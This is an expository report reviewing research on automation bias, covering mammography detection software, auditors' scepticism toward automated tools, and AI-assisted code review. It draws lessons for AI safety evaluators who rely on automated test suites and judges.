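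Radiology offers a closer parallel to a clean pass. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The reader can see the whole image, including the unmarked areas, just as an evaluator can read the saved transcripts. These studies are therefore more relevant to replies that a judge has mislabelled than to failures a suite never tested for, which leave no transcript to read.

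*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place in eleven, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's output, and 19 others judged them without it. Readers with the output recalled the patient in 21% of their readings of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for readers without it.

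After six experienced readers reviewed these cancers, the researchers removed six that were probably undetectable on a mammogram, including four of the unmarked ones. The table excludes those six.

| Type of case | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (9) | 55% | 67% |
| Cancer, unmarked (5) | 33% | 54% |
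| Healthy, marked (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 6% | 12% |

The 21-point gap for unmarked cancers is weaker evidence of omission errors than its size suggests, because it comes from only five cancers and the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software recalled fewer cases of every kind, including cancers the software had marked correctly, where it should have helped. Readers in that group may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

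Subtracting the nine-point gap for correctly marked cancers leaves about 12 points for the missing marks. Even that may be too high, because a group that recalls 81% has little room to improve. The odds of recall (the chance of a recall divided by the chance of no recall) in the group with the software were 58% lower for unmarked cancers and 53% lower for correctly marked ones, which is almost the same. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of missing marks than the 21% and 46% suggest.

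Another study avoids part of this problem. Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports that doctors identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without the software and 30.1% with it. For marked cancers the figures were almost equal, at 82.7% and 83.1%, so a general reluctance to recall patients can't explain the drop. The loss of about seven points is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than Alberdi's 21.

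### Good readers and difficult cancers

Alberdi's study was a follow-up to a larger British trial, in which 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms both with and without the software. The trial found no significant average effect on how many cancers or healthy cases the readers judged correctly. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether gains for some readers had masked losses for others.

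They scored each reader's ability without the software as

$$\text{ability} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalled and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader did not recall. Someone who recalled cases at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The researchers called a cancer difficult if at least half the readers had missed it without the software.

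With the software, the 44 lower-scoring readers did slightly better on the 45 easier cancers, by 1.6 percentage points, but the six best readers did worse on the 15 difficult ones. Those six caught 40% of the difficult cancers without the software and about 26% with it, a drop of 14.5 points that put them slightly below the 29% that the other 44 readers caught unaided.

The loss is about 13 of 90 readings, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 26 points. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Some of the best readers had probably been lucky without the software, and that luck would not carry over to their reading with it. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' ability scores had no statistically significant correlation with the share of cancers they caught. But when they split the cancers by whether the software had marked them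 correctly, they found no significant effect on the best readers in either group, so the drop may have had little to do with missing marks.

There is firmer evidence that the software tended to miss the cancers that readers also found difficult. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. An aid like this adds little where people most need help. An evaluator who estimates a test suite's coverage from known failures could check for this weakness by calculating coverage separately for failures that colleagues had overlooked.

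### Failing to look, and looking but dismissing

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by ending the search too soon, or by seeing something odd and deciding it is harmless because the software did not mark it. Alberdi and colleagues think both happen. In the British trial, when readers had been unsure about a healthy woman's mammogram, the software tended to move them towards the correct decision not to recall her. They showed no such shift on cancers. The software has no mark for "healthy", so the readers probably took the lack of marks as reassurance.

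An evaluator could make the second kind of mistake even while reading every transcript. For example, a reply that surrounds a phishing email with warnings is ambiguous, and a "safe" label beside it may be enough to convince the evaluator that the reply is safe. Counting the transcripts an evaluator opened would not detect this mistake.

Misplaced marks could also draw attention away from a cancer, but this does not seem to be the main problem, because in Alberdi's study a mark in the wrong place seems to have done less harm than no mark. The gap between the groups was 12 points when marks were misplaced and 21 points when there were none, although the researchers did not test that difference.

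*Optimal computer aided detection low prevalence cancers* (2022) found in experiments with rare cancers that people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the software's marks than when the marks appeared immediately, and they did not raise more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to in only 34% of trials, so having an aid available does not mean that people will rely on it.

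### Trust, workload and shared responsibility

Parasuraman and his colleagues expected constant reliability to be a problem because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that forms when someone first uses it and strengthens each time it behaves the same way. Software whose performance varies gives people reason to revise that view. The researchers' results fit this explanation, but they did not measure what participants believed about the software.

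When Skitka asked her students how many events their aid announced, they guessed 81% on average, but the true figure was 94%. So people can over-rely on an aid without believing it is nearly perfect. Students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to make fewer errors themselves. (The relationship is reversed in the report's text, but the correlations in its table are negative.) Distrust may have made these students more careful, or careful students may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

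The second explanation would also be a problem for evaluators. In the simulators, a fault that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds. Similarly, an evaluator who rarely reads the replies a judge has passed will see few of its mistakes, so the judge will seem more reliable to them than to a colleague who checks. Experience with a suite can therefore increase trust in it without providing much evidence that the trust is justified.

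Competing tasks matter, since people monitored efficiently when they had nothing else to do. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three flight tasks at a time. People did better on some of the tasks they still performed by hand, though the benefit faded with practice. Participants also overlooked many small irregularities the researchers had planted in the automated tasks, reporting 50% of those in steering, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. By contrast, Skitka's students who had the aid steered no better than those without it, and found the session just as difficult.

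People may also treat an aid as a colleague who shares the responsibility. Students in Skitka's study rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly missed more events that the aid didn't flag (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). They gave these ratings after the session, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

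Adding a second person may not prevent these oversights. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. She then tested 48 pairs and 48 individuals in her flight simulator, and the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. Requiring two people to sign off on a release may therefore offer less protection than it appears to, particularly if both read the same score.

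Rare problems are harder to keep looking for, and this could make over-reliance worse, but the direct evidence is limited. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments on detection software, one with rarer targets. A strong warning about the software's mistakes reduced over-reliance, and the result was similar when targets were rarer. Serious failures in a suite's output may be much rarer than the problems in most of these studies. Half of Alberdi's cases were cancers, whereas an evaluator may have to find two harmful replies among several thousand.

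### When checking less is reasonable

Alberdi and colleagues raise the objection that people should check a good aid less, and their own data support it. In the original trial, each set of 60 mammograms included only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. An unmarked case therefore had an 8% to 25% chance of being cancer, compared with a third for all cases, so readers were right to treat a lack of marks as evidence against cancer.

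In the follow-up study, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or 33%. The researchers had hidden the change so that readers would not adjust to it. Ten of the 20 readers later completed a questionnaire comparing the new set with the old ones. Four said the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although it had missed far more. Five found it more useful than before because it placed fewer distracting marks.

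Evaluators can face a similar change even when no one is hiding it. Suppose the bank's team carefully tested a judge on last year's chatbot and found that it rarely missed a harmful reply. The new chatbot writes longer answers, with the harmful part buried in the middle. If the judge now flags fewer replies, the team may conclude that the chatbot is safer or that the judge is raising fewer false alarms. Relying on the judge was reasonable last year, but the team can't tell from this year's scores that it no longer is.

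A sensible choice to save effort can't explain everything, though. Parasuraman's participants whose software alternated between high and low reliability caught more of its misses than those whose software had constant reliability, and they did no worse at steering or managing fuel. The constant group therefore gained nothing measurable from watching less closely. A person weighing the effort of watching against its benefit should also have watched more closely when the software missed seven malfunctions per block than when it missed two.

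Skitka's wrong instructions are another difficult case. The students could check each instruction against gauges and a map they knew to be accurate, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong ones, and 23% of them followed all six. Any effort they saved did not improve their steering. They were only earning course credit and may have had little reason to try harder, but that does not explain why professional pilots remembered cues that were not there, since someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should remember skipping it.

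### Experience and the missing average effect

Experience does not seem to solve the problem. According to the 2010 review, both novices and experts show complacency and automation bias, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. More recently, researchers in Germany and the Netherlands tested how an AI system's suggestions affected radiologists at every level of experience. They had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists most. They concluded, as Inside Precision Medicine reported, that radiologists using such a system may develop automation bias, which can make their readings less accurate.

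Povyakalo's results suggest why experts might lose more in some cases. When the software misses a difficult cancer, a reader who would have found it unaided can miss it too, while a reader who would have missed it anyway is no worse off. If the same is true of AI evaluation, the person most at risk is the experienced red-teamer who would otherwise have spotted an unusual failure. No experiment here tested that, and experienced red-teamers may also know more about how judges fail.

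The British mammography trial found no effect on average. In the framing experiments, a mild description of the software's drawbacks made no difference, but the stronger warning reduced over-reliance. That reduction is hard to reconcile with the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

An average effect of zero can mean that an aid has no effect, or that it helps with some cases and hurts with others. It is hard to tell which from the mammography trial because individual decisions varied so much. The same reader made a different decision about the same case in about 28% of comparisons between readings with and without the software. A team testing whether a suite biases its evaluators could easily have the same problem, so it should count the failures the suite caught separately from those it missed. The suite could raise the total number found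 while making evaluators less likely to find the failures it missed.

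## Do financial auditors question automated tests less than they should?

Financial auditing is a closer match for AI evaluation than the work of pilots and radiologists, who look for individual problems. An auditor checks some of a company's records, decides what the results imply about the rest, and signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The company has usually set a deadline and wants a favourable opinion. An evaluator who has to approve the bank's chatbot is in a similar position, with a test suite that covers some of what could go wrong and a product team waiting for approval.

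Automation bias would also undermine auditors' duty of professional scepticism, which is to question evidence and follow up warning signs. Inspectors often trace poor audits to a lack of scepticism, according to Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions*. Researchers can measure scepticism by recording whether auditors ask for more tests, report a problem to their manager or propose a correction to the accounts, and a safety evaluator can do the equivalent of each.

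### The same work from a tool and from a colleague

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors who relied on an automated tool's work were less sceptical of it than auditors who relied on identical work by a member of their team. According to Tilburg University, the effect occurred in structured audit tasks, which have set steps and leave little room for judgement.

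Because the work was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. But the result doesn't prove that auditors trusted the tool too much. Software is less likely than a tired colleague to skip a row or mistype a figure, so some extra confidence in it may be reasonable. The auditors could also have been more suspicious of their colleague than necessary.

Software and people tend to make different kinds of mistakes. A colleague might misread one invoice in a hundred, while a tool with the wrong date format will misread all of them. An auditor can spend less time looking for random slips in a tool's work, but should spend more time checking its setup. The same applies to an evaluator checking an automated judge that searches for the word "sorry".

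Peters also tested a remedy. Putting auditors in a "counterarguing mindset", in which they generate arguments against a position, reduced the effect of automation on their scepticism. Evaluators could similarly list reasons why a clean pass might be wrong before deciding whether to accept it. Peters's result makes this worth testing, but it does not show that evaluators would think of the right reasons. For example, an evaluator who has never considered other languages may list only objections about English.

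Peters then tested whether auditors who had relied on a tool were less vigilant in later tasks, and found no evidence of this spillover. This may matter more to evaluators than the main result. If misplaced trust affects only how people check the tool's own work, an evaluator could skim the suite's results and still test the chatbot carefully in Spanish. But one experiment can easily miss a small effect, and an experimenter gives participants the later task, whereas evaluators have to decide for themselves that Spanish needs testing.

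Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments on how automating one task affects auditors' later work. Auditors would either work through a bank's estimate of its loan losses or prompt a generative AI system to do it. The first experiment would then measure junior auditors' motivation, and the second would measure how well more senior auditors judge the next task. The researchers predict that automation will reduce motivation and so worsen later judgements. If they are right, an automated test suite could make an evaluator less careful on other tasks even if the evaluator does not trust the suite much.

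### Following up a warning from an inherited test

Most evaluators who run Garak did not write its probes. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether auditors treat a test differently when someone else has developed it. The study gave 173 auditors in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience, a made-up audit of one division's sales.

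Most of the auditors received five charts, four of which were consistent with the company's reported sales growth. The fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of customers and employees, which is a warning sign of fraud when sales are supposedly rising. The auditors also read in their instructions that the work was about to go over budget and that the filing deadline was close, so they had a reason not to follow up the warning.

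One group helped to develop the charts by writing down what data they would use and drawing one of the charts, though not the one with the warning. A second group learned that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. A third group also received a memo from Sam listing the hours spent collecting the data, checking it and drawing the charts. All three groups then worked from identical charts.

| Who developed the charts | Asked for more testing | Raised the warning with management or their own manager |
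|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 54% | 37% |
| A colleague | 26% | 21% |
| A colleague, who supplied a memo | 34% | 47% |

The study appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2025. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* quotes Brazel as calling the rise from 26% to 34% substantial, but it was not statistically significant in the 2023 draft. The memo had a much clearer effect on whether auditors raised the warning. Auditors who developed the charts showed a clear advantage in asking for more tests, but only a marginal one in raising the warning.

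Auditors who inherited the charts were about as likely as the others to notice the warning. When the researchers asked afterwards about inconsistencies in the data, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the warning. They were also similarly confident that the charts were reliable, so excessive trust does not seem to explain the lack of action. Li and colleagues attribute it to weaker "psychological ownership", the feeling that a test is one's own. Auditors who had helped develop the charts rated this feeling 4.7 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for those who inherited them.

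Ownership explains the memo's effect less well. The memo did not significantly increase requests for more tests through ownership, and it helped only auditors who scored above average for empathy. Among those auditors, 55% raised the warning with the memo and 11% without it, but the 11% is only about two people. The memo may work for some other reason, such as making the charts seem more important.

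This experiment compares inherited tests with self-made ones. It does not compare automated work with manual work, because a person made the charts in every version. A further group received the data without any charts, and comparing it with the group that inherited charts comes closer to comparing manual with automated work. In the group without charts, 53% raised the warning, against 21% of those who inherited charts, although the two groups did not differ significantly in asking for more tests. The auditors without charts also spent 42% longer on the data than those who had helped develop the charts.

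The closest parallel for an evaluator is a failure that the judge flags correctly but nobody pursues. The charts already showed the problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people search beyond a test they inherit. A memo about the hours Sam worked would not help them do so, because an evaluator would need to know which languages, attacks and kinds of conversation the suite's developers had left out.

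Auditors may also ignore warnings because a tool produces too many false ones. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that scepticism towards red flags was low when the tool had a higher rate of false positives. This is partly sensible, since a flag from such a tool is weaker evidence, but it becomes a problem when auditors dismiss real warnings without checking them. A keyword rule that marks refusals as successful attacks could have the same effect on people who read Garak's hit log, causing them to miss real failures even when the log lists every one.

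### A sophisticated tool and the boss's wishes

A supervisor's preferences can change how auditors use a tool. Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, asked auditors to assess a complex estimate. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, the 84 participants, recruited through one researcher's professional network, had to decide whether a client had reasonably valued one of its business units. The client's analysis contained planted errors and inconsistencies that made the unit look more valuable than it was.

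The researchers told some participants that the partner in charge thought previous audits had been too sceptical, and told others that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors gave too much weight to evidence for the client's value if they believed the tool was sophisticated, but not if they believed it was less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, their beliefs about the tool made no difference. Koreff and Perreault explain that auditors expected the partner to judge a conclusion that suited the client more favourably when the tool seemed sophisticated.

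This differs somewhat from automation bias, because the auditors were responding to a person's wishes as well as to a tool, and they may have understood the evidence. But evaluators could easily face a similar situation. Suppose the bank's head of product complains that the last safety review needlessly delayed a launch, and the team has just bought a suite advertised as the most advanced available. The evaluator may find a clean pass easier to accept because it will be easier to defend. Making the suite's limits clearer would not remove that incentive.

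### Monitoring after companies automate their accounts

Experiments like these last about an hour, and each covers a single case. Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, instead followed real companies over several years. Ashraf searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "automation" in the section of US companies' filings where they must disclose material changes to their internal controls. The study concerns companies that automated their own accounting, not auditors who automated their tests.

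Automation seems to have helped. Companies that introduced it had 61.8% lower odds of a material weakness, a serious flaw in the controls meant to keep accounts accurate. If 10% of companies would otherwise have had such a weakness, about 4% would have one with automation. Companies that automated also had fewer restatements, which are corrections to published accounts.

Monitoring increased in the early years after automation, when companies paid higher audit fees and their audit committees met more often. In later years both measures were lower, and share prices reacted more strongly when companies disclosed control weaknesses. Ashraf takes this as a sign that people relaxed their oversight once automation appeared to be working, and that the remaining failures became more serious.

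Other explanations also fit these findings. Auditors can reasonably charge less for checking a company whose controls have improved. Investors may react more strongly to a failure at an automated company because they did not expect one. Automation could also have prevented mostly minor failures, leaving ones that were worse on average though none had itself become worse. The fall in monitoring is reasonably good evidence that oversight changes with experience, but weaker evidence that oversight fell too far.

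The benefit could also outweigh the drawback, as in Skitka's flight simulator, where an aid weakened people's checking but still left them better off overall. In the example above, the number of companies with a weakness falls by a factor of about 2.5, so the total harm would fall unless the average failure became more than about 2.5 times as serious. Ashraf also cites research by Fedyk and colleagues, who found that audit firms' own use of AI improved their audits.

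An AI developer could track how many transcripts its evaluators open for each release and look for the same rise and fall. But a fall alone would not show that the evaluators were checking too little.

### When auditors trust a machine too little

Some experiments have found the opposite of automation bias: algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment on this aversion with 170 auditors from the Big Four accounting firms, who had an average of four years' experience. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Their own firm's evidence suggested the bank had set aside too little, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers did not want to change the allowance.

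Some auditors received this evidence from the firm's human specialists, and others received it from an AI system called Amadeus, with the same methods and results. The researchers also varied whether the bank had estimated the value of the property behind its loans by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its staff's judgement. Both methods gave managers equal room to manipulate the result. The table gives the average correction auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

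| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Uniform use of market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors proposed a correction 43% smaller if the contrary evidence came from AI. When the bank had relied on staff judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference to the size of the correction.

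The result is somewhat fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who had answered questions about the case wrongly, and the combined effect of source and method is not statistically significant if those people are included. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so the result may apply more to auditors who are new to AI than to those who use it every day.

The more recent *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that aversion can come from how auditors feel about their own skills. It describes experiments with highly experienced auditors, who mostly ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. The team recruited them through major audit firms in the Netherlands and had them answer on paper and in person to avoid distractions (Gies Business, 2026).

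The auditors first wrote about the importance of either their weakest or their strongest skills. They then received a specialist's advice that a client had made an aggressive assumption in valuing an asset. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version, but the specialist had relied on AI more heavily in some versions than in others. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent, while those who had written about their strongest skills did not. In a second experiment, writing about their strengths led auditors to give AI-supported advice more weight than a neutral group did.

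Peecher and colleagues point out that this distrust did not make auditors more sceptical of the client. By dismissing the advice, they accepted more of the client's aggressive estimate. Similarly, an experienced red-teamer who sees a test suite as a threat to the craft could dismiss a real failure it has found. AI evaluators are probably less likely to distrust a suite for the same reason as the auditors, since they are unlikely to count software among their weakest skills.

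Familiarity with AI may also matter. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment with financial managers, whose accounts auditors review. At companies that used AI, managers accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Using AI may have made these managers trust it, or companies whose managers already trusted AI may have adopted it sooner. Either way, an evaluator who works with AI all day probably has more in common with these managers than with auditors who had never used it.

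### Why both errors occur

The type of task accounts for some of the conflict. Peters found too little scepticism of tools in structured work, where people expect software to be accurate. The aversion experiments used subjective estimates, with no correct answer to look up. A test suite does both kinds of task. Counting how many of 840 replies contain a phrase is structured, while deciding whether a phishing email "for staff training" is harmful is subjective. Evaluators might therefore trust the suite's counts too much and its judgements too little.

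Auditors' reactions may also depend on whether the result is welcome. In the aversion experiments, the AI-supported evidence contradicted the client, and accepting it meant proposing a correction that the client did not want. An evaluator is in the same position when a suite flags a serious failure just before a launch, but not when it reports a clean pass. The type of task and whether the result is welcome may each explain part of the difference. To separate them, researchers would have to give auditors both welcome and unwelcome results, from both a tool and a colleague, on both kinds of task, and none of these experiments did that.

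A wish to avoid trouble with the client can't by itself explain the results. If that were the auditors' only motive, they should also have discounted the AI system when the bank relied on staff judgement, and they did not do so to any significant degree. They seem to have needed a respectable reason to side with the client. A product team could give an evaluator such a reason by explaining, with a detailed log, that a flagged conversation depended on an unrealistic prompt. Sometimes that explanation will be right, so the evaluator still has to read the transcript.

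Over-reliance on a test suite and aversion to it could both favour release, if an evaluator accepts a clean pass too readily and also dismisses a flagged failure too readily. Telling that evaluator to trust the suite less might correct the first mistake but make the second worse. An experiment on evaluators should therefore include runs in which the suite wrongly passes a model and runs in which it correctly fails one.

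### What audit regulators ask for

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) warned in 2021 that automated tools can lead to automation bias and over-reliance. ICAEW's *Over-reliance on automation* (2024) quotes the IAASB's example of a tool that analyses financial information for possible errors in the accounts. The auditor still has to consider circumstances that the tool's analysis leaves out, such as ineffective controls or high staff turnover in the accounting department. The warning applies almost unchanged to AI evaluation, since it matches Apollo Research's point about the arrangements around a model.

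Academics have asked the IAASB to go further. In comments on its proposed standard for audit evidence, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommended practical examples of how to limit errors of judgement when auditors use technology. They also wanted auditors to consider whether a tool should provide the main evidence or only supplement traditional methods. An AI safety evaluator could decide this separately for each risk, relying mainly on the automated suite to test for known English jailbreaks and mainly on people to test for a new kind of fraud.

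In November 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance meant to help audit firms stay independent when they use technology such as AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). The FRC also told firms not to overhype their AI to sell clients additional services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). That warning concerns conflicts of interest, but Koreff and Perreault's experiment suggests that hype could also affect a firm's own auditors.

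*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2017 warning from US regulators that auditors might rely too much on advanced technology. It also notes that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, had criticised auditors for relying too little on their human specialists. The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, warned in an October 2026 practice aid that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

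The advice from the Dutch regulator, AFM, is easier to put into practice. Its *12 building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025) calls for results that someone can verify or replicate, and makes the external auditor ultimately responsible for them. It also tells firms to monitor how their tools affect audit quality. AI safety test suites already partly meet the first condition by saving transcripts, although a model may reply differently when a test is rerun. Formal responsibility may not change much by itself, since Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

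Monitoring a tool's effect on quality means checking the people who use it as well as the software. An AI developer could give two groups of evaluators the same model with a few known failures, show only one group the suite's results, and compare what the groups find. Audit researchers usually have to invent a client for such a test, but a developer that has recorded the failures customers found after release can use last year's chatbot.

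## Do code and document reviewers look beyond what a tool flags?

Code reviewers have a choice much like an evaluator's after a clean pass. Before a change goes into a shared program, a second developer reads it for mistakes, often after an AI tool has commented on it. The reviewer can deal with the tool's comments and approve the change, or keep looking for problems the tool did not mention. Code also suits experiments, because researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many each reviewer finds.

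### Planted faults and a GPT-4 review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Some faults were serious, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Others were comments that did not match the code, or duplicated code.

The 29 participants, nearly all of them working developers, wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they had no tool. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to. In the third, they started from a complete list of the planted faults. The researchers had written this list and used ChatGPT to reword it, but they told participants it was automated.

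| | No tool | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the review provided (average) | none provided | 42% | 100% |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Points in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Points the developer added (average) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
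| Time taken (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points on average. They also kept looking and added nearly five points of their own, but few of those were planted faults. Their reviews were longer than those of developers who started from nothing, but found no more of the planted faults. Two outside developers rated the planted faults as more severe than the other points that GPT-4 or the unassisted reviewers raised.

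The developers don't seem to have been trading accuracy for speed. Assisted reviews took longer on average, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. Assisted reviewers were not significantly more confident either. They may have used up their attention checking GPT-4's minor comments, which is a different problem from trusting it too much. An evaluator working through a long list of false alarms could run out of attention in the same way.

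The fall from 484 lines to 371 is weaker evidence of a narrower search than it looks, because each assisted review covered about as many lines as each unassisted one. The total fell because more of the assisted reviewers' comments were on the same lines, which would happen to some extent whenever they kept comments from the same GPT-4 review. The figure matters more for teams, because if two evaluators both start from the same suite's report, the second may add less than a second evaluator who starts without it.

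### How much assisted reviewers should have found

Let c be the share of faults the tool finds and h the share a person finds alone. If the two find faults independently, a person who searches as hard as ever and adds the results to the tool's should reach

$$c + (1-c)\,h = 0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.50 = 0.71$$

The assisted developers reached 50%, about 21 points below the 71% estimate. That estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median and assumes that people find the faults GPT-4 missed as easily as any others. If GPT-4 found only faults the developers would have found anyway, the expected result is exactly 50%, and the experiment contains no sign of automation bias. The true expected figure is probably between 50% and 71%, since the mammography software also tended to miss the cancers that readers found difficult. The study's data are public, so someone could narrow this range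 by checking how often the unassisted developers found the faults GPT-4 missed.

Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may be too small to detect real effects, and they call for replications. Their published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4's review that runs from about half the odds of finding a planted fault to about double. A developer who would find 50% of the faults unaided could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with the review. The 71% lies just outside this range, but the real range is wider because the calculation treats each developer's several decisions as independent.

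### Errors that the software left unflagged

Winkler and Vogelsang (2018), in *Using Tools to Assist Identification of Non-Requirements in Requirements Specifications*, compared how people with and without a tool handled the same errors that the tool had not flagged. Specifications for car parts mix binding requirements with background information, and someone has to label each item as one or the other. Students in Berlin corrected the labels in two real specifications, one for windscreen wipers and one for electric windows. Each group worked on one document with software that flagged labels as possibly wrong, and on the other by hand.

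Students using the software failed to correct 90% of the errors it had not flagged, compared with 62% of the same errors for students working by hand. The comparison rests on only 21 reviews, too few for significance tests. Students using the software also introduced about half as many new errors, so they may have been less willing to change anything without a flag. Unlike Alberdi and colleagues, Winkler and Vogelsang divided people into groups at random, so the software is a more likely cause of any such reluctance in their study.

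Whether the software helped overall depended on how many false alarms it raised. In the wiper document, half of the software's 24 warnings were correct, and students who used it corrected more errors and worked faster than those who reviewed by hand. In the window document, only 12 of the software's 70 warnings were correct, and students who used it corrected 45% of the errors they examined, compared with 61% for those who reviewed by hand.

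### Better tools since 2024

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of Tufano's experiment with human reviewers and a newer model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI agents that review code, still relies on the original experiment for its warning against over-trust. Recent research has mostly measured the tools without human reviewers.

The results depend heavily on the kind of code. On small benchmark programs, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs, though they also rejected around 15% of sound ones when asked to explain their verdicts. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) took changes from real projects, turned points that human reviewers had raised into automatic tests, and had a coding agent revise each change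 using only the AI reviewers' comments. Four review tools together solved about 40% of these tasks. The AI reviews often covered different aspects of the code from the human ones, and the benchmark does not count good points that the human reviewers had not made. These results date from March 2026, so later tools may do better.

Ignoring what a tool doesn't flag matters less when the tool is better. If a person would find half of the faults the tool misses, checking only flagged items leaves 29% of all faults needlessly undetected when the tool finds 42% of them, but only 5% when it finds 90%. This is a good argument for relying on a strong code review tool for small, self-contained programs. Safety evaluators can't apply the argument as easily unless they know what share of faults their test suite catches.

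### Automated review at work

Developers may behave differently once they know a tool well. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied three software projects at Beko, a home-appliance company, before and after the company started using a review bot based on GPT-4. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments on each proposed change, and developers marked 73.8% of them as resolved. Human reviewers left an average of 0.31 comments per change before the bot was introduced and 0.28 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

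Two of the projects changed in opposite directions, which the average does not show. In one, human comments rose from 0.14 to 0.29 per change. In the other, they fell from 0.37 to 0.08, and the time taken to close a change fell from about six hours to three. The drop in comments could mean that reviewers left the work to the bot, or that the bot had already made the comments they would have made. The study did not count faults missed in review. One of the 22 developers who answered a survey worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That would be an omission error, but the developer did not report seeing one.

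Older kinds of automation may also have changed what reviewers look at. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews in six open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run a project's tests whenever someone proposes a change. For changes that involved tests, reviewers' comments on the test code fell to a median of zero, and they discussed defects in the tests less. Faulty tests can hide faults in the program, so checking them less would be worrying. The equivalent for an evaluator would be to read a suite's scores without examining its prompts or its judge. However, reviewers can read test code without commenting on it, and the projects differed considerably.

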